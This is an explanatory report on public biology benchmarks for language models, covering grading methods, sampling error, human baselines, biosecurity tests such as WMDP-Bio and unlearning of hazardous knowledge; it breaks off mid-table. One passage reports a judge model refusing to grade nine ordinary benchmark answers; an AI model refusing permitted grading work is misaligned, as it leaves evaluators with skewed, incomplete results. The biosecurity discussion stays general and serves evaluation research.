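# Public biology benchmarks for language models: what they cover and where they fall short

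## What a biology benchmark is and who publishes them

A biology benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a fixed scoring rule, that researchers use to compare how well AI models handle biology. Most of these models are language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and write text in reply to a request. Some benchmarks resemble university exams. Others use tasks from scientists' everyday work, such as finding a number in a paper's supplementary files, working out why an experiment failed, or turning raw sequencing data into a result. In *BixBench3*, Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 6.8 hours and $43 per task for AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as web search or a command line over many steps.

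People who build AI tools for research follow the scores to learn whether a model is useful to a laboratory, while people who work on biosecurity want to know whether the same model could help someone cause an outbreak. A single score can interest both groups because much laboratory skill is dual-use, meaning useful both for beneficial research and for causing harm.

### One item from start to finish

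Benchmark makers call each question or task an item. For example, one item in LABBench2, a suite by the research company Edison Scientific, asks the model to design primers. Laboratories copy a chosen stretch of DNA with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which requires two primers, short pieces of DNA that fix where the copying starts at each end. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) explain in *LABBench2* that a staff biologist writes a template for such items, and the team fills it with different sequences or data to make 20 of them. The model receives the instruction and a DNA sequence, which the testers can paste into the prompt, attach as a file or leave for the model to look up. The item is open-response because the model writes out the primers itself.

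Many primer pairs would work, so no list of correct answers could be complete. The team therefore wrote a verifier, a program that checks answers. It simulates a PCR with the primers the model proposed, so it can accept a pair that the biologist never thought of.

Testers run a model in a harness, which is the software, tools, prompts and limits around it. The harness can affect the score as much as the model does. In *SpatialBench*, Workman, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the same 146 data-analysis problems in several harnesses. It scored 38.4% in a basic harness and 61.7% in one from their own company, LatchBio. A published score therefore applies to a model in a particular harness, and a laboratory with a different set-up should not expect the same result.

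The primer item could also have been a multiple-choice question, answered with a letter, that listed one good primer pair and three wrong options, called distractors. Or it could have asked for a page of advice on the whole experiment, which no simple program can check. Each form needs its own scoring method, and each method fails to measure some things.

### Option keys, verifiers, judges and rubrics

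The simplest grading method is an option key, where a program compares the model's chosen letter with the correct one. This costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time. The research organisation FutureHouse used a key for all 2,457 questions of LAB-Bench, the forerunner of LABBench2, because it did not consider models reliable enough to grade free answers in most categories (Rodriques, 2024, *LAB-Bench*). But a key doesn't show how a model arrived at its letter. Rodriques reported that some models could not deduce any of the answers to the hardest questions, about planning DNA experiments, but still beat chance by declining the harder ones and guessing on the easier ones after ruling out unlikely options. His remedy was better distractors and a check in which people grade answers to the same questions in open form.

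Using a verifier to check answers removes the need for answer options, which eliminates most of the guessing. *BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026), from the software company Benchling, applies this method to molecular cloning, which means joining pieces of DNA and copying the result in cells. The agent writes a complete protocol in a small formal language, and a simulator executes it. The protocol passes if it runs and ends with one isolated product that matches a hidden target sequence, whatever steps it uses. A plausible-looking plan fails if its two primers would stick to each other, a fault that a hurried human reader could easily miss.

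A verifier applies only the rules programmed into it, and a simulation can misjudge what would happen in the laboratory. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) had a model write scripts for a laboratory robot that assembles DNA. All three physical runs worked, a higher success rate than the same kind of task had shown in simulation. They suspect this was because a human assistant in the laboratory passed error messages back to the model until the script ran, while in simulation the model did not always test its own work.

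Some graders compare the model's output with one published result, which can penalize a correct answer. *BixBench3* asks agents to redo the analysis of published studies and scores their data files against the originals. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that a scientifically valid alternative method could score low because its output differs, so they prescribe the method in the prompt. This makes the grading fairer, but the benchmark no longer tests whether an agent can choose a method. Any mistake in the original study also becomes part of the answer key. Claude Opus 5's overall score dropped to 0.41 partly because it put some files in the wrong format on three of the 20 tasks. For *SpatialBench*, Workman and colleagues instead looked for questions whose answer holds under any reasonable choice of algorithm. They also had agents look for shortcuts before accepting a problem.

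A reader has to grade answers that involve advice, interpretation or judgement, using a rubric, which is an expert-written list of weighted criteria. *LifeSciBench*, an OpenAI benchmark by Liu, Ho and colleagues, includes a task in which the model receives data from a slide of a cervical tumour and must group the tissue spots, name the cell types and recommend one or two targeted therapies. The rubric's criteria include 10 points for identifying two groups as tumour, 5 for recognising one as a type of connective-tissue cell, and 6 for suggesting a particular drug while acknowledging that it is not yet standard care. The listed points add up to 76, and an answer needs 70% of them to pass. An answer that earned every point for the analysis and the list of drug targets but recommended no treatment would score 51 points, or 67%, and fail. A multiple-choice answer key could not show that such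 an answer was mostly right.

Graders using a rubric give points only for what its writer foresaw, so a good idea that is not on the list earns nothing, and a response that covers many possibilities may pick up points that a more decisive one would miss. Expert graders are also expensive, which is why Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) turned to automated grading in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, a report from the American research institute RAND. The usual substitute for an expert is a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. It can read thousands of free-text answers, but it can also be wrong about biology in the same way as the model it is grading. In *BenchBench-Cloning*, the judge for ten of the tasks was GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the eight systems being tested. Sivakumar and colleagues repeated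 the grading with Claude Mythos 5.1, another of the eight. In their design principles for biosecurity tests, Liu and colleagues at SecureBio prefer checking answers with a program to having people or models grade them, because others can reproduce the check.

Several newer suites combine grading methods. For those ten tasks, Benchling multiplies the program's score by the rubric score, so good reasoning cannot make up for a wrong DNA sequence. LatchBio's *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) grades the final scientific conclusion pass or fail and uses rubrics only to identify where an agent went wrong.

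### What the numbers mean

Three measures recur and are easy to confuse. Accuracy is the share of all items that a model gets right. Coverage is the share it attempts, and precision is the share of attempted items that it gets right, so accuracy equals coverage times precision. LAB-Bench can distinguish them because its questions include an "Insufficient information" option. Inspect Evals' *LAB-Bench*, an open implementation of the test, counts an item as not attempted if the model picks that option. Suppose a model attempts 50 of 100 items and gets 30 right. Its coverage is 50%, its precision 60% and its accuracy 30%. Another model that attempts all 100 and gets 45 right has lower precision but higher accuracy, both 45%. Which model is better depends on whether a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, as it often does in a laboratory.

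Guessing inflates accuracy on multiple-choice tests by a predictable amount. With four options per question, a model that can answer 40 of 100 questions and picks at random on the other 60 will get about 15 of those right and score about 55%. If it can also rule out two wrong options on each of the 60, it will get about 30 right and score about 70%. On an open-response version of the test, it would score closer to 40% in either case.

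Most reports compare model scores with a human baseline, the score of people, usually experts, on the same items under stated conditions. How to interpret the baseline depends largely on those conditions. For *ABC-Bench*, SecureBio recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of bench work in molecular biology or cloning and two years of programming. They had up to five hours per task, earned $200 for each one they finished and could not use AI, which the testers checked with screenshots. Mean scores on the three tasks ranged from 0.20 to 0.33, each based on only nine to 13 people. Someone who took the full five hours to finish a task earned $40 an hour, which may not have been enough to get every expert's best effort.

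LAB-Bench had a more obvious problem of this kind. Rodriques wrote that evaluators often found the cloning questions too laborious to be worth answering, so the human baseline for them may be unreasonably low. The people could also use any tool except AI chat programs, while the models had no tools. Low human scores don't always mean that people were careless, though. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems with viruses, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own sub-fields, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*.

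Then there is chance in the selection of items. If the n items are a random sample of all those the makers could have written, and a model gets a proportion p right, the 95% sampling error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

in either direction. At p = 0.5 and n = 322, a published size of the Virology Capabilities Test, this comes to 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points. At n = 14, the number of complete cloning tasks in LABBench2, it comes to 0.26. A model that solves half of those tasks could have a true success rate anywhere from 24% to 76%, and a lead of one or two tasks over a rival is very weak evidence of anything.

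Repeated runs don't fully make up for a small number of tasks. Sivakumar and colleagues gave each system five attempts at each of their 15 construct-design tasks, but the 95% interval for the best score, 42.7%, still ran from 22.7% to 64.0%. Extra attempts help measure how consistently a model handles those 15 tasks, but finding out how it handles others would require more tasks.

The formula can also understate the error for a large benchmark. The DNA-sequence part of LABBench2 has 400 items, for which the formula gives an error of about 5 points at p = 0.5. But those items come from 20 templates with 20 variants each, and a model that cannot do one variant will often fail others from the same template. If a model always got either all or none of a template's variants right, the test would in effect contain 20 items and the error would be about 22 points. The actual error is somewhere between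 these two figures.

### Who builds the benchmarks, and why

FutureHouse built LAB-Bench to measure progress towards its stated goal of automating scientific research. Rodriques argued that most science tests of the time measured knowledge, and that a model had to match people on practical tasks to be worth having as a collaborator, though this alone would not be enough. Edison Scientific, which shares senior researchers with FutureHouse and has the same goal, continued the work with a successor. Laurent (2026) counted 1,892 tasks in the February announcement, *LABBench2*, while the May paper reports 1,912. Edison also has a product interest, as its *Benchmarks* states that the results inform the development of its own agents, including a research system called Kosmos.

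SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, designs its benchmarks around the risk of misuse. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, describe a shift from asking whether a model knows biology to asking whether it expands people's ability to do harm. The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio made with the Center for AI Safety, measures an AI system's ability to "troubleshoot complex virology laboratory protocols" (Center for AI Safety, *An Expert Virology Benchmark*). SecureBio keeps several other tests private, including one on human pathogens, and licenses evaluations to AI companies. Mueller and Donoughe call it an open question how scores translate into real-world risk.

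RAND's work also has a security purpose. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents on choosing and operating specialised biological software. They found that the agents could carry out the first steps, which could lower the expertise a malicious user needs.

AI companies use benchmarks from both traditions. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists the Virology Capabilities Test and parts of LAB-Bench among the three benchmarks most common in the companies' assessments of biological risk. LAB-Bench's makers wrote it to track useful progress, but companies now also use parts of it to look for danger, so a rising score can be read as a sign of progress or of greater risk.

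Commercial publishers tend to build tests around the work their customers do. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) presents the benchmark as a test of whether models can support realistic research in biotechnology and drug development, where grading only the final answer is often not enough. Benchling, which sells software to laboratories, drew 50 of its 65 cloning tasks from notebooks that scientists keep on its platform. Larus-Stone, a Benchling representative, told R&D World that some rival tests measure "book learning". LatchBio works on spatial biology, the measurement of molecules in their original position in a tissue, where it sees data accumulating faster than biologists can analyse it. All three companies have something to sell to the scientists whose work they test, and OpenAI and LatchBio also ran their own systems on their benchmarks.

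The table lists the main suites, but its question count for the Virology Capabilities Test is uncertain. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* gives 322 questions, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 279 for the full test, 172 of which need images. Some developers run only the text questions, so two scores on the test may not cover the same questions.

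| Suite | Publisher and year | Items | Format | Purpose | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench | FutureHouse, 2024 | 2,457 | Multiple choice | Track the automation of research | Rodriques |
| Virology Capabilities Test | SecureBio and Center for AI Safety, 2025 | 322 (279 in a later count) | Multiple choice, text and images | Gauge dual-use laboratory skill | AI Frontiers |
| SpatialBench | LatchBio, 2025 | 146 | Data analysis, checked by program | Measure and improve data-analysis agents | Workman and colleagues |
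| LABBench2 | Edison Scientific, 2026 | 1,912 | Open response, some with verifiers | Track the automation of research | Laurent and colleagues |
| ABC-Bench | SecureBio, 2026 | 3 tasks, up to 10 variants each | Agent tasks, checked by program | Gauge biosecurity-relevant skill | Liu and colleagues |
| LifeSciBench | OpenAI, 2026 | 750 | Free response, rubric | Test support for applied research | OpenAI |
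| BixBench3 | Edison Scientific, 2026 | 20 tasks, 138 graded outputs | Agent tasks, compared with published results | Test study-length data analysis | Koch and colleagues |
| BenchBench-Cloning | Benchling, 2026 | 65 | Agent tasks; simulator, checks and some model judging | Test the planning of cloning experiments | Sivakumar and colleagues |

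## Exam questions on biological knowledge

Researchers tested language models on exam questions before anyone built benchmarks around laboratory work. An exam question is short, has one agreed answer and needs no tools, so an answer key is usually enough to mark it. Five such question sets still appear in work on AI and biology: MMLU, PubMedQA, BioASQ, GPQA and WMDP-Bio. They range from school biology to specialist virology.

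### School and university biology in MMLU

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a general exam with 57 subjects, including law, physics and history. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) report in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* that students collected its 15,908 questions from free online sources, such as practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Every question has four options. The biology questions fall under high school biology, college biology, anatomy, medical genetics and virology, each with at least 100 test questions. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) lists 144 test questions for college biology, 135 for anatomy and 100 for medical genetics. One anatomy question asks what controls body temperature, sleep and appetite, with the adrenal glands, the hypothalamus, the pancreas and the thalamus as options.

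These questions mostly test recall, and models did badly on them in 2020. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% across all subjects in MMLU, where guessing would give 25%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 90%, an estimate based partly on guesses where exam statistics were unavailable. When asked how many chromosomes human body cells contain, GPT-3 answered 23 with 97.5% confidence. The correct answer is 46, in 23 pairs.

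By 2024 the college biology questions left little room for improvement. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 scored 93.9% on them but only 58.2% on virology. The lower score is more likely due to faulty questions, on which a model that knows virology can still lose marks, than to weak knowledge of the subject. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reports inaccuracies in 57% of the virology items its reviewers examined, against an estimated 6.49% for MMLU as a whole.

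### Questions from the research literature

*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a model can draw a conclusion from a study's results. Many papers in PubMed, the main search engine for biomedical articles, have a question as their title and usually answer it at the end of the abstract. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues used the title as the question, removed the conclusion from the abstract and asked for "yes", "no" or "maybe". In one item the question is whether taking statins before heart bypass surgery reduces the risk of an irregular heartbeat afterwards. The abstract gives rates of 16% with statins and 33% without, and the answer is yes.

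Two medical students labelled 1,000 such questions, of which 500 form the test set. One could read the paper's conclusion and the other could not, and they dropped any question on which they couldn't agree. A person working without the conclusion scored 78.0%, and the best model of 2019 scored 68.1%. The model's score is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always answered "yes" would score 55.2%. Nearly all the papers are studies of people, so the test covers clinical research much better than laboratory biology.

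Some testers leave out the abstract, as in *MedCite* (2025), which turns a reading exercise into a test of memory or literature search. The answer key suits this version less well because it records what one paper concluded. A model that draws on later, better studies could give the right answer and be marked wrong.

BioASQ is a yearly competition. According to *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025), it began with two tasks, sorting biomedical documents by topic and answering questions with passages from papers, and has since added others. According to *SEMA-RAG* (2026), experts write the questions to reflect what biomedical researchers need to know, often about links between genes and diseases or how proteins interact. Some questions require a yes or no, and others a single fact, a list or a summary. The 2019 edition had 2,747 training questions and 500 test questions. Researchers who test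 language models often use only the yes/no questions, because those are the easiest to mark. *MedCite*, for example, used 618 of them. Two BioASQ scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same edition and the same selection of questions.

### GPQA and questions that a web search cannot answer

GPQA, the Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A benchmark, is much harder. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 four-option questions so that a web search would not be enough to answer them. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts in the right field scored 65%, while skilled people from other fields scored 34% despite spending over half an hour per question on average with full web access.

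Most published scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out, and OpenAI reports 96% for GPT-6 Astra. The 96% is not comparable to the experts' 65%, because the experts' figure is for the larger set and Diamond keeps only questions that experts got right. The 96% is also a poor guide to performance in biology, because it amounts to about eight wrong answers and does not show how many of them were in biology.

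### WMDP-Bio as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge

WMDP-Bio is the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which researchers at the Center for AI Safety, SecureBio, Scale AI and other organisations released in 2024. The full benchmark has 4,157 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. Li and colleagues list 1,520 biology questions, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used a public set whose parts add up to 1,273, so here too the version behind a score is worth checking. The questions are at the level of the specialist literature, and many come from open-access papers on subjects such as virology and viral vectors (viruses that carry genes into cells, with uses in gene therapy).

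A public exam on how to build a biological weapon would help people build one. Li and colleagues therefore divided biology into general knowledge that a model should keep, expert knowledge close to the hazard, and the hazardous knowledge itself, and wrote questions only about the second group, as a proxy for the third. The questions cover things a person would need to learn first, things closely related to the hazard, or single components of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality, and two more judged whether it was too sensitive to publish.

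To test whether the proxy works, two open models were given the public set and 122 biology questions that had been removed as too sensitive. Both models scored about the same on the two sets. This is useful evidence that scores on the public questions track more dangerous knowledge, though it comes from only two models. The private questions were also multiple choice, so the comparison cannot show that either set tracks what someone could do with a model's help.

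### Removing knowledge from a model

WMDP was also meant as a test of unlearning, the removal of a body of knowledge from a trained model. A good method should push the WMDP score down towards 25%, the level of guessing, and leave scores on other exams alone. Li and colleagues tried this with a method of their own called CUT. They first measured how a model's internal activity changes when the prompt calls it a novice in a subject instead of an expert. Then they retrained the model to minimise

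L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget measures how far the model's activity on hazardous text is from the novice-like state, L_retain measures how much its activity on ordinary Wikipedia text has changed, and α sets their relative weight.

On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, CUT lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 65.5% to 29.3%, while the overall MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The college biology score barely changed, but the MMLU virology score fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, so CUT had removed introductory as well as expert knowledge of virology. The virology questions are faulty, as noted above, but their faults are unlikely to explain such a large drop on the same questions. In a separate test on the computer-security questions, a little further training restored the lost knowledge.

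O'Brien and colleagues instead kept the knowledge out from the start, by training models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on text from which they had filtered documents about dual-use biology. These models scored much lower on WMDP-Bio than one trained on unfiltered text, and their scores stayed low through 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material.

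### Why a high score is weak evidence of danger

GPT-4 scored 81.6% on WMDP-Bio in 2024, and xAI's Grok 4.5 reportedly scores near 91%. Li and colleagues themselves warn against reading too much into such scores. A model may know the separate facts but be unable to combine them into a workable sequence of steps. It may have memorised the papers behind the questions without understanding them. Choosing the right answer also doesn't show that a model would give users the information in a helpful form when they needed it.

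Critics add that materials and equipment are the real obstacles to an attack, so a test of knowledge measures the wrong thing. Li and colleagues reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may lower those obstacles, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around them. This is a fair case for measuring knowledge, but a score of 90% still doesn't show that a model is dangerous.

They regard a low score as more informative, because a model that lacks the knowledge probably can't pass it on. This reasoning is weaker for models that can search. In a separate test by O'Brien and colleagues, the filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The same researchers point out that a person with the search tool could have found the passage without the model, so the model may add little help. Even so, a low score on a closed-book exam is weak evidence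 of what an agent with web access can do.

### Answering from the options alone

A model can also score well above chance on WMDP-Bio without seeing the questions. When O'Brien and colleagues showed three models only the four answer options, the models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. Guessing would have given 25%, and always picking the longest option gives 46%. The highest-scoring model is unlikely to have memorised the test, because its training data reportedly ended before WMDP came out.

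An invented question shows how this works. Suppose an exam asks why the leaves of many trees turn yellow in autumn, and offers these options:

- A. The roots stop taking up water.
- B. Chlorophyll breaks down, so yellow pigments that were already in the leaf become visible.
- C. Frost turns the sap yellow.
- D. Insects eat the green layer.

Option B stands out even without the question. It is the longest option and the only one that gives a mechanism, because the writer put more care into making the right answer precise than into the wrong ones. It is also the only option that a biologist would accept as a general statement about leaves. Better distractors would be about as long as the answer and true in their own right, for example that sugars travel from leaves to roots, or that pores in most leaves close at night, so that choosing the answer would require reading the question.

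All three models got 405 of the 1,273 questions (31.8%) right from the options alone. If they had been guessing independently, all three would have been right on about 20. O'Brien and colleagues kept the other 868 questions as a more robust version. They also made a second version of 1,076 questions, in which the model is never shown the options together. The tester measures the probability the model assigns to each option on its own, adjusts for length and counts the most probable one as the model's answer. The table gives their results for four small open models.

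| Model | All questions | The 405 answerable from options | The other 868 | Options not shown together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model by O'Brien and colleagues | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Gemma-3 4B Instruct | 63.9% | 85.7% | 53.7% | 38.1% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.3% | 86.7% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |

Llama's score falls by 26 points between the first column and the last. Fewer lucky guesses explain only part of the drop, because any exam is harder without options to compare, even for a model that knows the subject.

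The 405 questions also test some biology. In some of them, as with the leaves, the right option is the only true statement, and recognizing that takes knowledge. Results from the filtered models suggest that this knowledge matters. With the stricter filter, the score fell from 73.3% to 49.1% on the 405 and from 43.2% to 34.7% on the other 868, so the model lost about half of its margin over guessing on each set. If the 405 tested only exam technique, removing biology from the training data should have made little difference to the score on them.

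The 405 easy questions can't account for the highest scores either. Even if a model gets all of them right, it must also get at least 87% of the other 868 right to score 91% on the full 1,273. A stronger model may find shortcuts in the 868 that the three test models missed, but today's leading models more likely know most of the answers. Shortcuts distort scores more in the middle of the scale, where they can make a small model look much better informed than it is.

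### What exam questions still do well

These exams now reveal little about differences between the strongest models. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds that many tasks in dual-use biology benchmarks are no longer informative. Newer sets such as Humanity's Last Exam aim for harder questions. But the older exams are still cheap to run, and anyone can repeat them. They suit comparisons like those in the unlearning and filtering experiments, where two versions of one model answer the same questions and most faults in the questions affect both. They can also still distinguish between small open models, which have plenty of room to improve.

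Fixed questions also allow comparisons across years, as long as the prompt stays the same. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU with up to five worked examples in the prompt, and about 37.7% without them. A six-point gap from the prompt alone is large enough to be mistaken for the improvement from a new generation of models.

An exam's coverage depends on where its questions come from, and courses change more slowly than research. *BioAlchemy* (Hsu, Gökdemir and colleagues, 2026) compared biology papers from 2020 to 2024 with question sets used to train models. Computational biology made up 45.3% of the papers but only 0.6% of the questions in a set taken from university textbooks, while botany made up 0.6% of the papers and 15.7% of the questions. These questions are used for training rather than as a benchmark, but MMLU draws on similar course material and probably has a similar imbalance.

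## Finding and reading papers, figures and databases

Exam questions test recall, but researchers often need facts they could not know in advance, such as a growth rate that appears only in one paper's third figure. Five of the eight question categories in FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, from July 2024, test whether models can find and read such facts: LitQA2 (research papers), SuppQA (papers' supplementary files), FigQA (figures), TableQA (tables) and DbQA (databases). The other three cover DNA sequences, laboratory protocols and planning cloning experiments.

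Rodriques reported that models at first fell far short of people in every category, except that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had slightly higher precision on tables. People had an advantage on papers, databases and supplementary files because only they could search. Figures gave a fairer comparison, since the image came with the question, but every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored close to chance, while people did well. Many of the figure questions require the reader to combine several parts of one figure, which Rodriques thought might explain why models found them so hard.

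### Why LAB-Bench needed a successor

By early 2026, leading models had matched or outperformed people on some parts of LAB-Bench. Laurent and colleagues regretted several compromises in its design. Multiple choice made grading easy, but scientists don't get a list of answers to pick from. Models received DNA sequences in the prompt, though in practice these are stored in files and databases. Models were also given the figure they had to read, while a scientist must first find the right paper and the right figure in it.

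LABBench2 removes the answer options and makes the model do more of the searching. It also adds questions about patents, clinical trials and the quality of sources. Its total of 1,912 tasks counts each figure and table question three times, once for each way of presenting it. Counting them once leaves 1,510 questions, 971 of them about finding or reading information.

The table lists those questions, which are all open-response. The best scores come from Laurent and colleagues' leaderboard, which Edison Scientific last updated on 23 March 2026.

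| Task | Questions | What the model receives | What it must find | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitQA3 | 168 | The question only | A fact in the text of one research paper | 85.1% |
| PatentQA | 121 | The question only | A fact in one patent | 90.9% |
| TrialQA | 120 | The question only | A fact about one clinical trial | 93.3% |
| FigQA2 | 101 | The question, with the figure, the whole paper or nothing | A fact in one figure | 66.3%, 64.4%, 42.6% |
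| TableQA2 | 100 | The question, with the table, the whole paper or nothing | A fact in one table | 95.0%, 88.0%, 70.0% |
| SuppQA2 | 125 | The question only | A fact in a paper's supplementary files | 36.8% |
| DbQA2 | 86 | The question only | A fact in a database record | 45.3% |
| Source quality | 150 | A study's identifier and a research question | Why experts excluded the study | 90.0% |

### Papers, patents and clinical trials

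LitQA3, like LitQA2, tests whether a model can find a particular paper and answer a question from its full text. Most of its questions are new, but some are reworded from LitQA2. To invent an example, a question could be how much a specific mutation slowed the growth of a yeast strain at 37 °C, when the paper's abstract mentions only that growth slowed. The model has to find the paper that describes the experiment, then find the number in it.

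Laurent and colleagues told question writers to make sure that only the intended source gave the answer and that no other source contradicted it. This rule makes a short answer key possible, but it leaves out a large part of real literature work, which is weighing papers that disagree.

PatentQA and TrialQA apply the same method to patents and trial records, which matter a great deal in drug development. Each question has to identify a single patent or trial, and some also require the model to read a table or figure in it. The best scores are higher than those on research papers, possibly because patents and trial records are free to read and follow a standard layout, while many papers are behind a paywall. Each set has only about 120 questions, so chance could account for part of the difference.

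An outside check supports the scores on papers. In June 2026, Generality Labs, which maintains a separate implementation of the benchmark by Laurent and colleagues, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on LitQA3 with tools. The model scored 79.9%, close to the original 81.5%. But the model used as judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to grade nine of the 168 answers, and the reported score excludes them. Counting all nine as wrong would lower the score to about 76%. A gap of a few points is therefore hard to interpret without checking for refusals by the judge.

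### Figures and tables in three modes

The original FigQA and TableQA gave the model an image and a list of options. For the new versions the team wrote fresh questions and set up three modes:

- In image mode, the model receives the question and a picture of the figure or table.
- In paper mode, it receives the PDF of the whole paper and has to locate the figure or table in it.
- In retrieval mode, it receives only the question and has to find the paper as well.

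Each mode adds one step to the one before, so the drop in score between them shows roughly how much harder that step makes the task. On figures, GPT-5.2 had the best score in all three modes. Its percentages correspond to 67 correct answers out of 101 in image mode, 65 in paper mode and 43 in retrieval mode. It got two fewer questions right when it had to locate the figure in the paper, and another 22 fewer when it also had to find the paper.

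The model answered a third of the questions wrong even when given the figure, and better search would not fix those errors. Tools may also help a little with reading figures. GPT-5.2 scored 56.4% in image mode without tools, so tools probably contributed to the 66.3% on the leaderboard, perhaps through code that crops and enlarges part of an image.

It would be natural to blame the 22 lost questions on poor searching, but that is probably only part of the cause. A model can also find the right paper and still fail to get a readable copy of the figure. GPT-5.2's 81.5% on LitQA3 means that it found the right paper for roughly four questions in five, or more. Suppose it did equally well at finding the papers for the figure questions, and then read the figures as well as it does in a PDF that someone hands to it. Its expected score in retrieval mode would be

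0.815 × 0.644 ≈ 0.52

The actual score was 0.43. This is a rough estimate, because the two sets use different questions and some figure questions may give fewer clues to the paper. But it fits Laurent and colleagues' finding that models had become fairly reliable at retrieving papers but still struggled to extract information from them.

Tables are easier than figures in every mode, with best scores of 95%, 88% and 70%. Reading a table mostly means finding the right row and column, while reading a figure may require estimating the height of a bar or matching a colour to a legend. A different model leads in each mode, so unlike the figure scores, these three don't show how much a single model's performance drops from one mode to the next.

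### Supplementary files

For most papers, much of what the study produced is only in supplementary files. These often contain what another laboratory would need to reuse the work, such as the full list of genes that responded to a drug or the exact recipe for a solution. SuppQA tested access to these files. Laurent and colleagues widened the task for SuppQA2, so that the answer may be in a supplementary figure, table or data file as well as in text.

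Scores on this task are the lowest of all the information tasks, with GPT-5.2 Pro leading at 36.8%. The same model also leads on LitQA3 with 85.1%, so finding papers in general is unlikely to be its problem. Laurent and colleagues suspect the cause is the variety of file types, which include PDFs, spreadsheets and images. A search tool that turns a web page into text may not help with a spreadsheet that the page only links to. If they are right, better tools could raise the score quickly without changing the model. However, they did not test this explanation, and harder questions could also explain some of the gap.

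### Databases

Biologists deposit DNA sequences, protein structures and many other kinds of data in public databases. DbQA, one of the hardest parts of LAB-Bench, consisted of multiple-choice questions that required using one or more of these databases. For DbQA2, the team first tried to find out which databases biologists actually use.

They had a language model go through 1,000 recent papers on bioRxiv, a site where biologists post papers before peer review, and identify where each study got its data and deposited its results. They ranked the databases by the share of papers that used them, reviewed the top of the list by hand and added others that in-house scientists recommended. Experts then wrote questions for the resulting 43 sources. The ranking makes the benchmark reflect current practice better than a list written from memory would, though it favours widely used databases over small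 specialised ones.

The question writers chose obscure details so that a model could not rely on what it learned in training. This seems to have worked, since GPT-5.2 scored only 7.0% without tools, and 5.8% when Generality Labs repeated the test.

The best score on the leaderboard is 45.3%, by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A database lookup can go wrong in ways that a text search does not. Suppose the task is to find the length of the protein made by a particular mouse gene. The database may hold a human gene with the same name, several versions of the mouse protein and an old record that has since been replaced. Each record contains a plausible number, but only one is right. The model has to account for how the database organises its records, use the correct identifier and read the correct field.

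DbQA2 has 86 questions, an average of two per database, so it cannot show which databases a model handles well. The sampling error on the top score is about 10 points either way, so the results can show that the task was hard for the models of early 2026 but cannot rank models with similar scores.

### Explaining why a study was excluded

The source-quality questions draw on systematic reviews, papers whose authors collect all the studies on a medical question and decide which are good enough to count. A review usually lists the rejected studies, with reasons. Laurent and colleagues made 150 questions from 100 open-access reviews. Each question gives the model the identifier of a rejected study and the review's research question, states that a panel of experts found the study unsuitable, and asks why.

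For example, a review might ask whether a drug prevents strokes better than no treatment. The panel might have rejected a trial because every patient took some dose of the drug, leaving no untreated group for comparison. Laurent and colleagues gave the model no checklist of common faults, because real studies have problems that no checklist covers.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.0%, but this is weaker evidence of good judgement than it appears. The question reveals that the study is unsuitable, so a model that would accept every study could still do well by explaining rejections after the fact. Asking the model to sort a mixture of accepted and rejected studies would be a stricter test. An agent with web search might also find the review itself, which is free to read, and copy the panel's reason. Conversely, a model could lose the mark for naming a real flaw that the panel did not mention.

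### How much harder LABBench2 is, and how much tools help

When Laurent and colleagues ran the same models on both suites, scores on LABBench2 were 26 to 46 points lower, depending on the model and the type of task. They attribute the drop to open answers and more realistic conditions, but their comparison can't separate the two effects. In the first section's example of guessing, the answer options alone added 15 to 30 points, so removing them could lower a score by that much without making the work any more realistic. The published results also cover only models, so they don't show whether a biologist would do better than 45% on the database questions.

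Giving models tools reverses part of the drop in scores. The next table shows the average scores of five models from Laurent and colleagues' leaderboard across the parts of LABBench2, including the sequence, cloning and protocol tasks.

| Model | Without tools | With tools and high reasoning effort | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
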